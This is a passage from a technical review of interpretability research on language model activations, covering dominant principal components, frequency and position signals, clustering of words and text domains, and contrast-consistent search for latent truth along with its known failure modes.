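PC1 is almost a measure of an activation's length, and the correlation between the two is above 0.999 in Pythia-1.4B. Delisle and Tan also tested whether PC1 predicts four other quantities: the logarithm of the current token's frequency in the data, the logarithm of its position, the entropy of the model's next-token prediction (how spread out the probabilities are) and the surprisal of the actual next token (the negative logarithm of its probability). In eight models, they fitted linear regressions on some articles and tested them on others. The table gives the range of $R^2$, the share of each quantity's variance that the regression explains.

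| Quantity | From PC1 alone | From the activation without PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | 0.00–0.01 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Position | 0.17–0.26 | 0.68–0.95 |
| Entropy | 0.02–0.06 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Surprisal | 0.02–0.32 | 0.19–0.34 |

Most links with PC1 are weak. The moderate score for position is about what we would expect from a direction that separates the first token from the rest. The high scores for surprisal come from Llama (0.32) and the two Gemma models (0.15 and 0.19), which add a marker at the start of the text. PC1 probably separates this marker from the other tokens, and the token after the marker is hard to predict because no text comes before it.

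Delisle and Tan compared PC1 with 32 random directions. PC1 clearly beat the 95th percentile of the random directions' scores only in Gemma-2-9B. PC1 has so much variance that most random directions include some of it. Random directions at right angles to PC1 did much worse on position, scoring 0.02–0.08.

In Pythia-1.4B, the size of a token's PC1 coordinate has a rank correlation of about 0.54 with its frequency, which seems to contradict the near-zero score for frequency. The results probably differ because a few extreme values determine the slope of a linear regression but have little effect on ranks. Ordinary tokens may well line up by frequency along PC1, but the differences between them are much smaller than the massive activations.

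PC1 also contains little information about meaning. Classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion averaged 79–86% accuracy with the full activations and 38–40% with PC1 alone, which is close to guessing. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Almost all the information useful for these tasks was therefore in the remaining variance, which in Qwen-2.5-7B is about a thousandth of the total.

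A property can have a high $R^2$ in the right-hand column and still take up little variance, because a regression, like a probe, can pick out a minor direction. Frequency, position and topic share the variance left after PC1.

### Token frequency

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that the first two principal components tracked word frequency in word2vec and GloVe, which predate transformers and give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Subtracting the mean vector and removing the top two or three of 300 components made clusters of word2vec vectors match human categories better. On one set of nouns, purity rose from 75% to 84%. For GloVe, purity stayed the same on two of the three datasets. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) cautions that frequency is useful for some tasks, such as separating function words from content words in search,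 and cites work in which removing the top components did not always help.

In transformers, researchers first noticed a few "rogue dimensions" that dominate measures of similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found them especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way.) *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked such dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training data. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers. The paper attributes the dimensions to the skewed distribution of words in text rather than to the architecture. That can't fully explain the massive activations in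 newer models, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues nearly eliminated them by changing the normalisation while keeping the same training data.

Frequency also matters in the last layer, but there it is the frequency of the token that the model is about to predict. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran eight models on 50,000 passages of 100 words each. They ranked all last-layer values by size and called a dimension an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. Unlike massive activations, which occur at a few tokens, these dimensions have extreme values for most inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions.

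Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Setting these to zero lowered the model's next-token accuracy from 43% to 34% and raised the number of distinct tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only these 36 kept and the rest set to zero, the model predicted just 195 distinct tokens. It chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, and its accuracy was 4.7%. Keeping 36 random dimensions instead gave an accuracy below 0.1%. The outlier dimensions thus push the model towards common words, and the other dimensions outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

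In five of the eight models, zeroing the outlier dimensions cut accuracy and increased the variety of predictions. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, it barely affected accuracy. In Stable-12B, it cut accuracy but reduced the variety of predictions.

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, found a similar default in a very different design, a small recurrent network that carries one state vector from token to token. When converted into a prediction, the network's average state favours the most common function words and punctuation, and its scores have a rank correlation of 0.46 with token frequency. In a smaller variant, the average state was also the top principal component. Wang trained only one copy of each model and did not test the effect of removing this direction.

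In middle layers, tokens may cluster by how common they are. In the last layer, they may cluster by whether a common word is likely to come next, which depends on grammar as well as on the token itself.

### Position and length

Activations also vary with position in ways that do not depend on massive activations. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto the feature's direction, then computed the rank correlation between the projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. For some features, at least one of these correlations exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Features that track position in the sentence or paragraph are common before layer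 10, while features that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model.

Some of these features may track more than a surface property. The paragraph features did not respond to newlines that the researchers inserted only for formatting, which suggests that they follow real paragraph breaks and that distance from the last newline was only a proxy for these breaks.

Input length can also affect pooled activations. Suppose the first token's activation has 100 times the norm of an ordinary one and the same direction in every text. It contributes a vector with five times the ordinary norm to the average over a 20-token text, but one with only the ordinary norm to the average over a 100-token text. This alone separates the two averages by four times the ordinary norm, so k-means on averaged activations would probably sort these texts by length. Last-token pooling avoids this problem,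 but it becomes even more sensitive to closing punctuation when a final full stop has a massive activation.

Activations also carry information about how much the model has left to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the combined activations from all layers to predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. They used three models with 7–8 billion parameters and seven datasets. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's average error on natural-language datasets was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a baseline that always guessed the dataset's median. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe was off by 42 tokens and the baseline by 59. Predicting from the prompt's text alone gave about half of that improvement.

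A second probe made a new estimate at every token. On GSM8K its average error was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for a simple countdown from the first estimate, so the activations gain information about length as the answer proceeds. The running estimate beat the countdown by more than a token in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often precedes a correction. It fell by 0.7 tokens at comparable points elsewhere. The model's activations may have reflected that more work lay ahead, or the probe may just have learned that "Wait" occurs in long answers. The comparison did not distinguish between these explanations.

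When tested on a new dataset, probes trained on natural language beat that dataset's baseline in 29 of 44 tests, while probes trained on artificial counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. So part of what a probe learns is specific to its dataset. The study does not report how much of the variance in activations is due to remaining length.

### Uncertainty about the next token

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average surprisal, so texts in an unfamiliar style have high perplexity even if the topic is familiar. Two datasets that differ in style alone can therefore differ in perplexity, and a direction that tracks the model's uncertainty could then separate them.

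Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a pair of SAE features that point in opposite directions and whose combined activity correlates strongly with the entropy of the next-token prediction. Both lie largely in a part of the activation space that has almost no direct effect on the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. They seem to work through the final normalisation, which scales the activation to a fixed length. A large value in this part of the space therefore shrinks everything else, which brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but by much less when the researchers held the normalisation factor constant.

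Uncertainty is also present in earlier layers. In Delisle and Tan's middle-layer regressions, the full activation explained 62–76% of the variance in entropy. Surprisal was harder to predict, at 20–55%, presumably because it depends on which token actually comes next. Neither study measured what share of the variance in activations uncertainty accounts for, or tested whether whole texts cluster by perplexity.

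### Surface variation that the model uses

Several of these properties help the model predict text, so they are not just noise. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue the same about the frequently active SAE features. They removed the subspace spanned by these features from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned almost no frequently active features, but it learned many when they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of rarer features. The frequently active features therefore reflect something in the activations and are not just a by-product of SAE training. However, the researchers could explain fewer than half of them and suspect that some are mixtures of rarer features.

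Models can also depend heavily on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value with the average across all tokens, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to a random direction changed the loss by about 0.01 at most. Using the average for each position instead brought the loss almost back to its original value in Llama, GPT-2 and both Gemma models. These models depend on a large value at the right position, but it can be the same for every text. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss fell only to 4.4, probably because its massive activations also occur at tokens whose position varies from text to text.

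The evidence that models use information about remaining length is narrower. Merzouk and colleagues tried three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and chose one. Adding the probe's direction to that layer's activations on GSM8K made answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. The direction can therefore influence length, but this does not show that the model normally relies on it to decide when to stop.

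## When do clusters of words and documents match their meaning?

Clustering activations often produces groups that people recognise, such as places in Germany or sentences from legal texts, even though a few tokens and simple properties account for much of the variance in activations. The best evidence that these groups reflect meaning comes from studies that compared them with independent labels, but some of those labels describe spelling or the dataset a sentence came from, rather than meaning.

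### Clusters of word occurrences

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered activations from BERT, a 12-layer language model that interprets each token using the words on both sides. They drew about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles, leaving out function words such as "the" and keeping at most 10 occurrences of each word. They then used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that least increases the variance within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer.

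Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Some of the distinctions were fine, such as separate clusters for decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money. But the annotators could accept any shared property, including a prefix or a hyphen, so the 87% may include clusters that reflect only spelling. Of the 174 labels they created, 152 referred to meaning.

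Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 last-layer clusters with existing categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to the category. Parts of speech, such as plural noun, matched 30% of the clusters, and capitalisation matched 23%. Semantic tags matched 10%, and groups from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, matched 4%. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, these matched 50% of the clusters.

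In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) found that more than 98% of the clusters that matched capitalisation, seemingly a surface property, consisted of named entities, such as people and places. Names and capital letters nearly always go together in English, so we can't tell from the match whether a cluster groups words by their capital letters or because they are names.

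Across layers, the clusters shift only partly from form towards meaning. Clusters of words that share a sequence of letters are most common in the embedding layer and become rarer in later layers, while clusters that match parts of speech are most common in the middle and upper layers. But clusters that match WordNet groups, such as words for family relations, are also most common in the embedding layer. Sajjad and colleagues point out that neither WordNet categories nor embeddings depend on context. It is therefore more accurate to say that the clusters shift from properties of the word itself, including its dictionary meaning, to its role in the sentence. However, clusters based on one surface property, a word's position at the start of a sentence, occur mainly in the last layers.

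Sajjad and colleagues applied the method to seven models and found that the share of clusters matching any category, averaged over layers, ranged from 44% in XLNet to 72% in XLM-R. The two multilingual models scored highest, largely because they split words into shorter pieces and group the words by those pieces. Shared letter sequences matched up to 48% of a model's clusters, while semantic tags matched at most 16% and WordNet groups at most 21%. A high overall score can therefore reflect spelling more than meaning.

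Two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave no reliable answer, and other numbers led to similar results. The activations may therefore have no natural number of groups, and 1,000 clusters may only divide them more finely than 500 would.

Agglomerative clustering compares every pair of points, which takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 activations. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) showed in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* that k-means needs far less computation and works at least as well on the same data. On a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech, 60% of k-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 48% of agglomerative ones. K-means also let them cluster much larger datasets and activations from Llama 2.

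The fine-tuning pushes activations apart by part of speech, and in the upper layers far more clusters matched the labels in the fine-tuned model than in the original BERT. So clustering recovers a property well once training has widely separated the activations by that property, as the two-property model predicts. The comparison is weaker evidence of how well k-means finds concepts the model wasn't trained to separate.

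### Text domains

Clusters of whole sentences can match the kind of text the sentences come from. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, European medicines documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged each sentence's last-layer activations and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the averages. This method resembles k-means, but its clusters are bell-shaped distributions that can stretch in some directions, and a sentence can belong partly to several clusters. The table gives purity as a percentage, which cannot fall below 20 with five equally large sources.

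| Model | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| word2vec | 53.7 | 68.1 | 73.4 |

The word2vec row shows results from averaging fixed word vectors, which ignores context and word order. BERT-base scores 34 percentage points higher with five clusters but only 15 points higher with 15 clusters, so vocabulary alone recovers much of the grouping. Whether the researchers first reduced the vectors with PCA hardly affected BERT-base with five clusters (88% against 86%) but made a large difference for GPT-2 (70% against 38%).

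The domain labels follow a common definition in which "a domain is defined by a corpus from a specific source", so they may not correspond to concepts. Each source also has its own topic, style and typical sentence length, and purity can't show which of these the clusters follow. The sentences that landed in the wrong cluster are more informative, because some of them differ in topic from their source.

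With five clusters, BERT-base misplaced about 1,230 of the 10,000 sentences. Some of these joined a cluster that matched their topic. For example, a subtitle about a high priest joined the Koran cluster, and one about the International Criminal Court joined the law cluster. Others seem to have been grouped by surface properties. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of which contained numbers. The subtitles cluster included 372 from other sources, and 61% of these had a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. Misplaced sentences were also shorter, averaging 12 tokens compared with 20 overall.

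The clusters therefore seem to reflect both topic and form. Aharoni and Goldberg take the sensible errors as a reason to define domains by clusters instead of by source, but those errors are selected examples. Measuring the role of topic would require topic labels that vary within each source, because documents on one topic can still group by source unless researchers correct for it. The distinction between topic and form matters less for their goal of choosing training sentences for translation systems, since a system that translates medicine leaflets benefits from sentences that match the leaflets in topic and style.

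Translation models also separate sentences by domain. In *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains* (2021), k-means clusters of sentences matched the domain labels better in an English–Estonian translation model than in XLM-R.

### Tight clusters without meaning

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, look for concepts in four recent language models using only the sign of each activation dimension. They run each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and record whether each dimension is above or below its average over the vocabulary. For each token, they find the 60 others whose signs best match its own, then split these neighbours according to the dimensions on which they disagree. The neighbours of "France", for example, split into names for its capital and names of other countries. A group counts as a concept only if its signs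 are more predictable than those of a random group of the same size. This produced between 37,000 and 682,000 groups per run, though the number depends on how readily they merge similar groups.

Another filter removes groups made up mostly of untrained tokens, such as reserved vocabulary entries that never appear in the training data. The model has not learned to distinguish these tokens, so their activations stay close together. Such a group is much more compact than a random one and would also get a high silhouette score, but its tokens have nothing in common except that the model has not learned them.

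Nalagatla and colleagues also checked whether each group's sign pattern ranks held-out members above random tokens. The average AUROC was at least 0.985 in every run. But any compact group would do well on this test, including a group of untrained tokens.

Two other results are better evidence of meaning. In copies of three of the models with random weights, the method found one group in 200 tries for one model and none for the other two. The single group included "widely", "itched" and "installed", which have no obvious connection. The groups in the trained models therefore come from training. The second test used words with two senses, such as "train", and concepts defined by hand-picked examples. In 69–83% of cases, the word matched the concept better in the sentence that used the relevant sense, compared with 50% expected by chance. Since the word is the same in both sentences, its spelling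 and overall frequency cannot explain the difference.

### Clusters with irregular shapes

Concepts need not form round clusters or lie along straight lines. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) scaled all activations to the same length and reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then grouped them with HDBSCAN, which can find clusters of any shape. Across nine models, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3, a median of only 45% of tokens belonged to any cluster. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones.

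A language model then labelled 46% of the clusters in Llama-3.1-8B as semantic and 45% as syntactic. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 40% and 53%. In both models, the current token alone best explained more than 93% of the clusters, so most of them may be close to groups of words.

Translation is a stricter test, because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. Specht and colleagues clustered English and Mandarin text together, then measured how much the cluster memberships of a sentence and its translation overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they paired the English sentences with random Mandarin ones.

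| Model | Translations | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 |

In the multilingual models, translations overlap more than random pairs of sentences, but at least 80% of the overlap also occurs between unrelated sentences. GPT-2, which learned mostly from English, shows almost no difference between translations and random pairs. Qwen3-32B's excess over random pairs is smaller than Qwen3-4B's, although without that comparison Qwen3-32B would seem to share the most concepts between the two languages. Some of the excess may come from punctuation and sentence structure, which translations tend to preserve.

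### How clustering compares with sparse autoencoders

In a toy test with 100 points in three clusters, *SplInterp* (2025) found that an SAE rebuilt the points more accurately than k-means did, but less accurately than k-means with one extra direction per cluster.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of local directions to language models. It uses a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which starts from k-means centroids and learns ten directions of variation around each one. The paper compares MFA with SAEs on a benchmark that alters selected parts of an activation and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Three tasks concern facts about an entity, such as its continent, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. MFA and SAEs use labels to select which centroids, directions or features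 to alter, while DAS uses labels to learn the directions themselves. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
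| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tests, though the comparison may favour it somewhat because the researchers trained MFA on the benchmark's own training examples and took the SAE scores from earlier work. When they used only the centroids on Gemma, accuracy on the three factual tasks changed by no more than about one point, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. An entity's continent evidently affects which cluster an activation belongs to, while answer position mostly shows up as variation within a cluster.

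Centroids also worked well for steering, which means changing an activation to make the model write about a chosen concept. The median score for moving activations towards a centroid was roughly twice that for using SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though not in every layer. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

SAEs have an advantage over sign groups when a classifier can use only a few features. Nalagatla and colleagues compared their sign groups with an SAE of similar size on four text-classification datasets, including news topics and occupations. With one feature, the SAE reached 89% accuracy and the sign groups 84%. With ten features the scores were 95% and 94%, and with 50 they were equal. The sign groups describe individual words, so a classifier that combines many of them may identify a document's topic largely from its vocabulary.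 The two methods can therefore score equally on this test without finding the same concepts.

### What the successful cases have in common

In most of these studies, no single difference in source or word frequency could dominate the clusters. Dalvi and colleagues used only news articles, so the type of source hardly varied, and their cap kept common words from dominating. Shafran and colleagues trained on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. But varied sources help only if the concept occurs across them. In the domain study, each of the five sources had its own topic, so grouping by topic could not be distinguished from grouping by source.

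The categories that clustering recovered were also common in the sample, with each domain making up a fifth of the sentences. A domain that made up 1% would have added a sixteenth as much variance at the same separation.

Finally, the researchers compared the clusters with labels that did not come from the clustering. This comparison can separate meaning from form when the labels are translations or word senses, but not when they are source labels. Labels can also be less independent than they look. Dalvi and colleagues used classifiers built on BERT to assign parts of speech to their news text. The classifiers learned from human annotations, but their errors may line up with BERT's own clusters.

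### Naming clusters afterwards

When no labels exist, researchers usually name a cluster after reading some of its members, or ask a language model to name it. Several names can fit the same members. One of Dalvi and colleagues' clusters contains superlative adjectives that end in "-est", so it could reflect either grammar or spelling. Researchers cannot tell which from the cluster's members if all of them have both properties. The word "honest" would help, because it ends in "-est" but is not a superlative.

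A cluster's name can also change the conclusion drawn from it. Another cluster contains "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". The researchers called it "feminine roles" and saw it as a sign of gender bias in BERT. "Family and household" would fit the same words, and would be the better name if the cluster also contains "father" and "butler".

People and language models also tend to find a pattern whether or not there is one. Shafran and colleagues let annotators answer "no pattern", but neither the humans nor the language model did so often. The annotators saw 12 texts at a time for the directions within a cluster. If a property holds for half of all texts, the chance that it holds for at least 10 of 12 random texts is 79/4096, or about 1.9%. An annotator who considers 100 independent properties like this has an 86% chance of finding at least one that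 fits. The share of clusters that receive a name therefore means little without the same figure for random groups of texts. Automated scores for SAE features have the same problem.

Comparisons between methods also depend on how strictly the labels are tested. Shafran and colleagues rated 96% of MFA's description of an activation as interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. An SAE feature counted only if its existing description fitted the text being examined. MFA's local component counted if annotators saw a theme among the activation's nearest neighbours that was weak or absent among the farthest points in the cluster. Those farthest points probably differ from the neighbours in many ways, so the contrast does little to narrow down the theme.

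Comparing a concept with similar ones tests its name more strictly than comparing it with random tokens. Nalagatla and colleagues ran this stricter test on their hand-picked concepts, checking for example whether the sign pattern for animals could distinguish them from foods and body parts. The average AUROC was still 0.977, which makes it less likely that the patterns pick out only broad categories such as concrete nouns.

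## Does unsupervised search for a model's knowledge find knowledge?

With clustering, researchers have to name the groups afterwards. They can instead state in advance a property that the concept must have, then search the activations for a direction with that property. Researchers have tried this with truth, using the property that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The search often separates true answers from false ones, but it can instead separate answers by an irrelevant word or by the opinion of a character in the prompt, because directions for these can have the same property.

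### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which answers yes/no questions from a model's activations alone. CCS avoids human labels because they may contain mistakes, and the model's own answers because they may repeat common misconceptions.

The method starts by turning each question $q_i$ into a contrast pair, two copies that differ only in the answer at the end. For "Are cats mammals?", the copy $x_i^+$ ends in "Yes" and the copy $x_i^-$ ends in "No". One copy is true and the other is false, and the task is to work out which is true.

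The researchers take the activation $\phi(x)$ at the last token of each copy. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the final word, so clustering them directly would give a "Yes" group and a "No" group. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract each set's own mean:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-.$$

They usually also divide by the standard deviation, though the method works without this step. They then train a linear probe $p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, whose output stands for the probability that $x$ is true. For each question the loss has two terms:

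$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\bigl[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\bigr]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero without distinguishing anything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

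The answer to a question combines both copies:

$$\tilde p(q_i)=\tfrac12\bigl[p(x_i^+)+(1-p(x_i^-))\bigr],$$

with "Yes" for values above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

They also tested a simpler variant without the loss. It finds the first principal component of the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+)-\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ and splits the questions by the sign of their projection onto it. The two copies of a question are nearly identical, so once the "Yes"/"No" difference is gone, truth should be the main difference left.

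Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly and the PCA variant 70.1%. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. The PCA variant does not use the consistency condition, so most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs. CCS trained on Amazon product reviews still averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so it had not just picked up the vocabulary of reviews.

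### Any yes/no property can minimise the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency condition perfectly. Burns and colleagues had argued that few properties other than truth would satisfy it.

Let $h(q)$ be any such property, equal to 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. It could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Consider a probe with the outputs $p(x_i^+)=h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-)=1-h(q_i)$. Its consistency loss is

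$$\bigl[h(q_i)-(1-(1-h(q_i)))\bigr]^2=\bigl[h(q_i)-h(q_i)\bigr]^2=0.$$

Its confidence loss is also zero, because either $h(q_i)$ or $1-h(q_i)$ is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so no probe has a lower loss. The probe's final answer is

$$\tilde p(q_i)=\tfrac12\bigl[h(q_i)+1-(1-h(q_i))\bigr]=h(q_i).$$

The probe therefore answers "Yes" exactly when the question has an even number of letters, and it has as low a loss as a probe that answers every question correctly. A second theorem extends this to probes with imperfect scores. For any probe and any yes/no property, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers follow that property.

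The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. The probe must give opposite outputs for the two copies, even though both have the same property. A probe that only detects whether the number of letters is even gives both copies the same output, so its consistency loss is 1, the worst possible.

With few questions, this hardly constrains the probe. If the activations have at least twice as many dimensions as there are pairs, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling that uses both answers, though the fit won't extend to new questions. With more questions, the probe can fit a property only if the activations contain a direction along which the two copies of a question differ one way when it has the property and the opposite way when it doesn't. If there are several such directions, which one the probe finds depends on how prominent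 each is, the prompt, the optimiser and the starting values. Truth may be the most prominent, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then deliberately made other properties prominent. They ran each method from 50 random starts on three models. The clearest results came from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on film reviews from IMDb. Each review has two copies, one that ends by describing its sentiment as "positive" and one that ends by describing it as "negative".

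In the first experiment, they appended a random word to both copies, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. CCS, PCA and k-means all identified the sentiment well without the extra word, but with it their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the random word instead, and many of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. In a PCA plot, the two sentiments still formed smaller groups within the two large clusters, so the activations contained the sentiment even though the methods didn't find it.

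The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the right topic for a text, the correct answer remained the most prominent difference in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means still found it. The random words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions.

The second experiment was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone imitates, and gave her opinion of the review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The researchers chose this opinion at random. The two copies then ended in "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though in T5-FLAN-XXL this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

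The methods may have found a different concept, Alice's belief, or the direction may only record whether the two opinion words in the prompt are the same, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. The second would be a surface property, and the experiment can't distinguish it from Alice's belief. Paraphrasing the opinion, for instance as "Alice loved it", would help to separate the two.

In a third experiment, the prompt only implies Alice's opinion. It gives examples in which Alice names the topic of a text correctly unless the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, while PCA and k-means still gave mostly right ones.

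Laurito and colleagues could not replicate this result on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. None of their CCS runs followed Alice, and the PCA variant was right about every company. But the model's own answers did follow Alice, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. So unsupervised search found the right answer when the model's output was wrong, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents Alice's implied opinion less prominently than Chinchilla does. If so, unsupervised search may become less reliable as models grow, but they did not compare models of different sizes.

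The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions and added no distraction. Asking Chinchilla to read each question literally and avoid myths improved the accuracy of the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, whether or not the prompt attributed this instruction to a "Professor Smith". The instruction doesn't change which answers are true, so a method that reliably finds knowledge should not depend on it. A researcher without labels also can't tell which prompt works best.

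### Why a shared property does not cancel

The success of "Banana" is puzzling because the word appears in both copies of a pair, so its contribution to the activations should vanish when the PCA variant subtracts one copy from the other. Laurito and colleagues explain this with the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two properties holds.

Suppose a model has a separate direction representing whether exactly one of "the answer is positive" and "the prompt ends in Banana" is true. This holds only for the negative copy in a "Banana" pair, and only for the positive copy in a "Shed" pair. The difference between the copies therefore points in opposite ways for the two words.

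In a simplified notation, let $s_i$ be 1 if "positive" is the right answer for review $i$ and −1 if it is wrong, and let $b_i$ be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The difference between the two copies is then

$$\phi(x_i^+)-\phi(x_i^-)=u+s_i\,d+b_i\,v+s_ib_i\,w.$$

$u$ is the effect of changing the answer word, $d$ is the effect of truth, $v$ comes from the XOR of the answer word and the random word, and $w$ comes from the XOR of truth and the random word. The direct effect of "Banana" has cancelled. If the sentiments and random words are balanced and independent, the average difference is $u$, so the usual normalisation removes only $u$ and leaves $b_i v$, which sorts the pairs by random word. If the vectors are at right angles and $v$ is the longest, the first principal component follows the random word. A CCS probe along $v$ can also achieve a low loss, since it gives opposite outputs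 to the two copies of every pair, as in the theorem.

The explanation assumes that the model represents such combinations linearly, not just that each property adds its own vector. Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence from Samuel Marks that models represent the XOR of arbitrary properties. The assumption is easier to accept in the Alice experiment, where the relevant combination is whether the answer agrees with Alice. Computing that would help a model predict what a speaker will say next.

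### Normalising within clusters

Cluster-Norm addresses this by normalising activations separately within each cluster. To keep truth from affecting the clusters, Laurito and colleagues cluster the average activation of each pair instead of the individual copies. Every pair has one true and one false copy, and one copy with each answer word, so these differences should cancel in the average while the direct effect of "Banana" remains. Ideally, HDBSCAN then separates the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs. Within each cluster, Cluster-Norm normalises the positive and negative copies separately, using each group's own mean and standard deviation.

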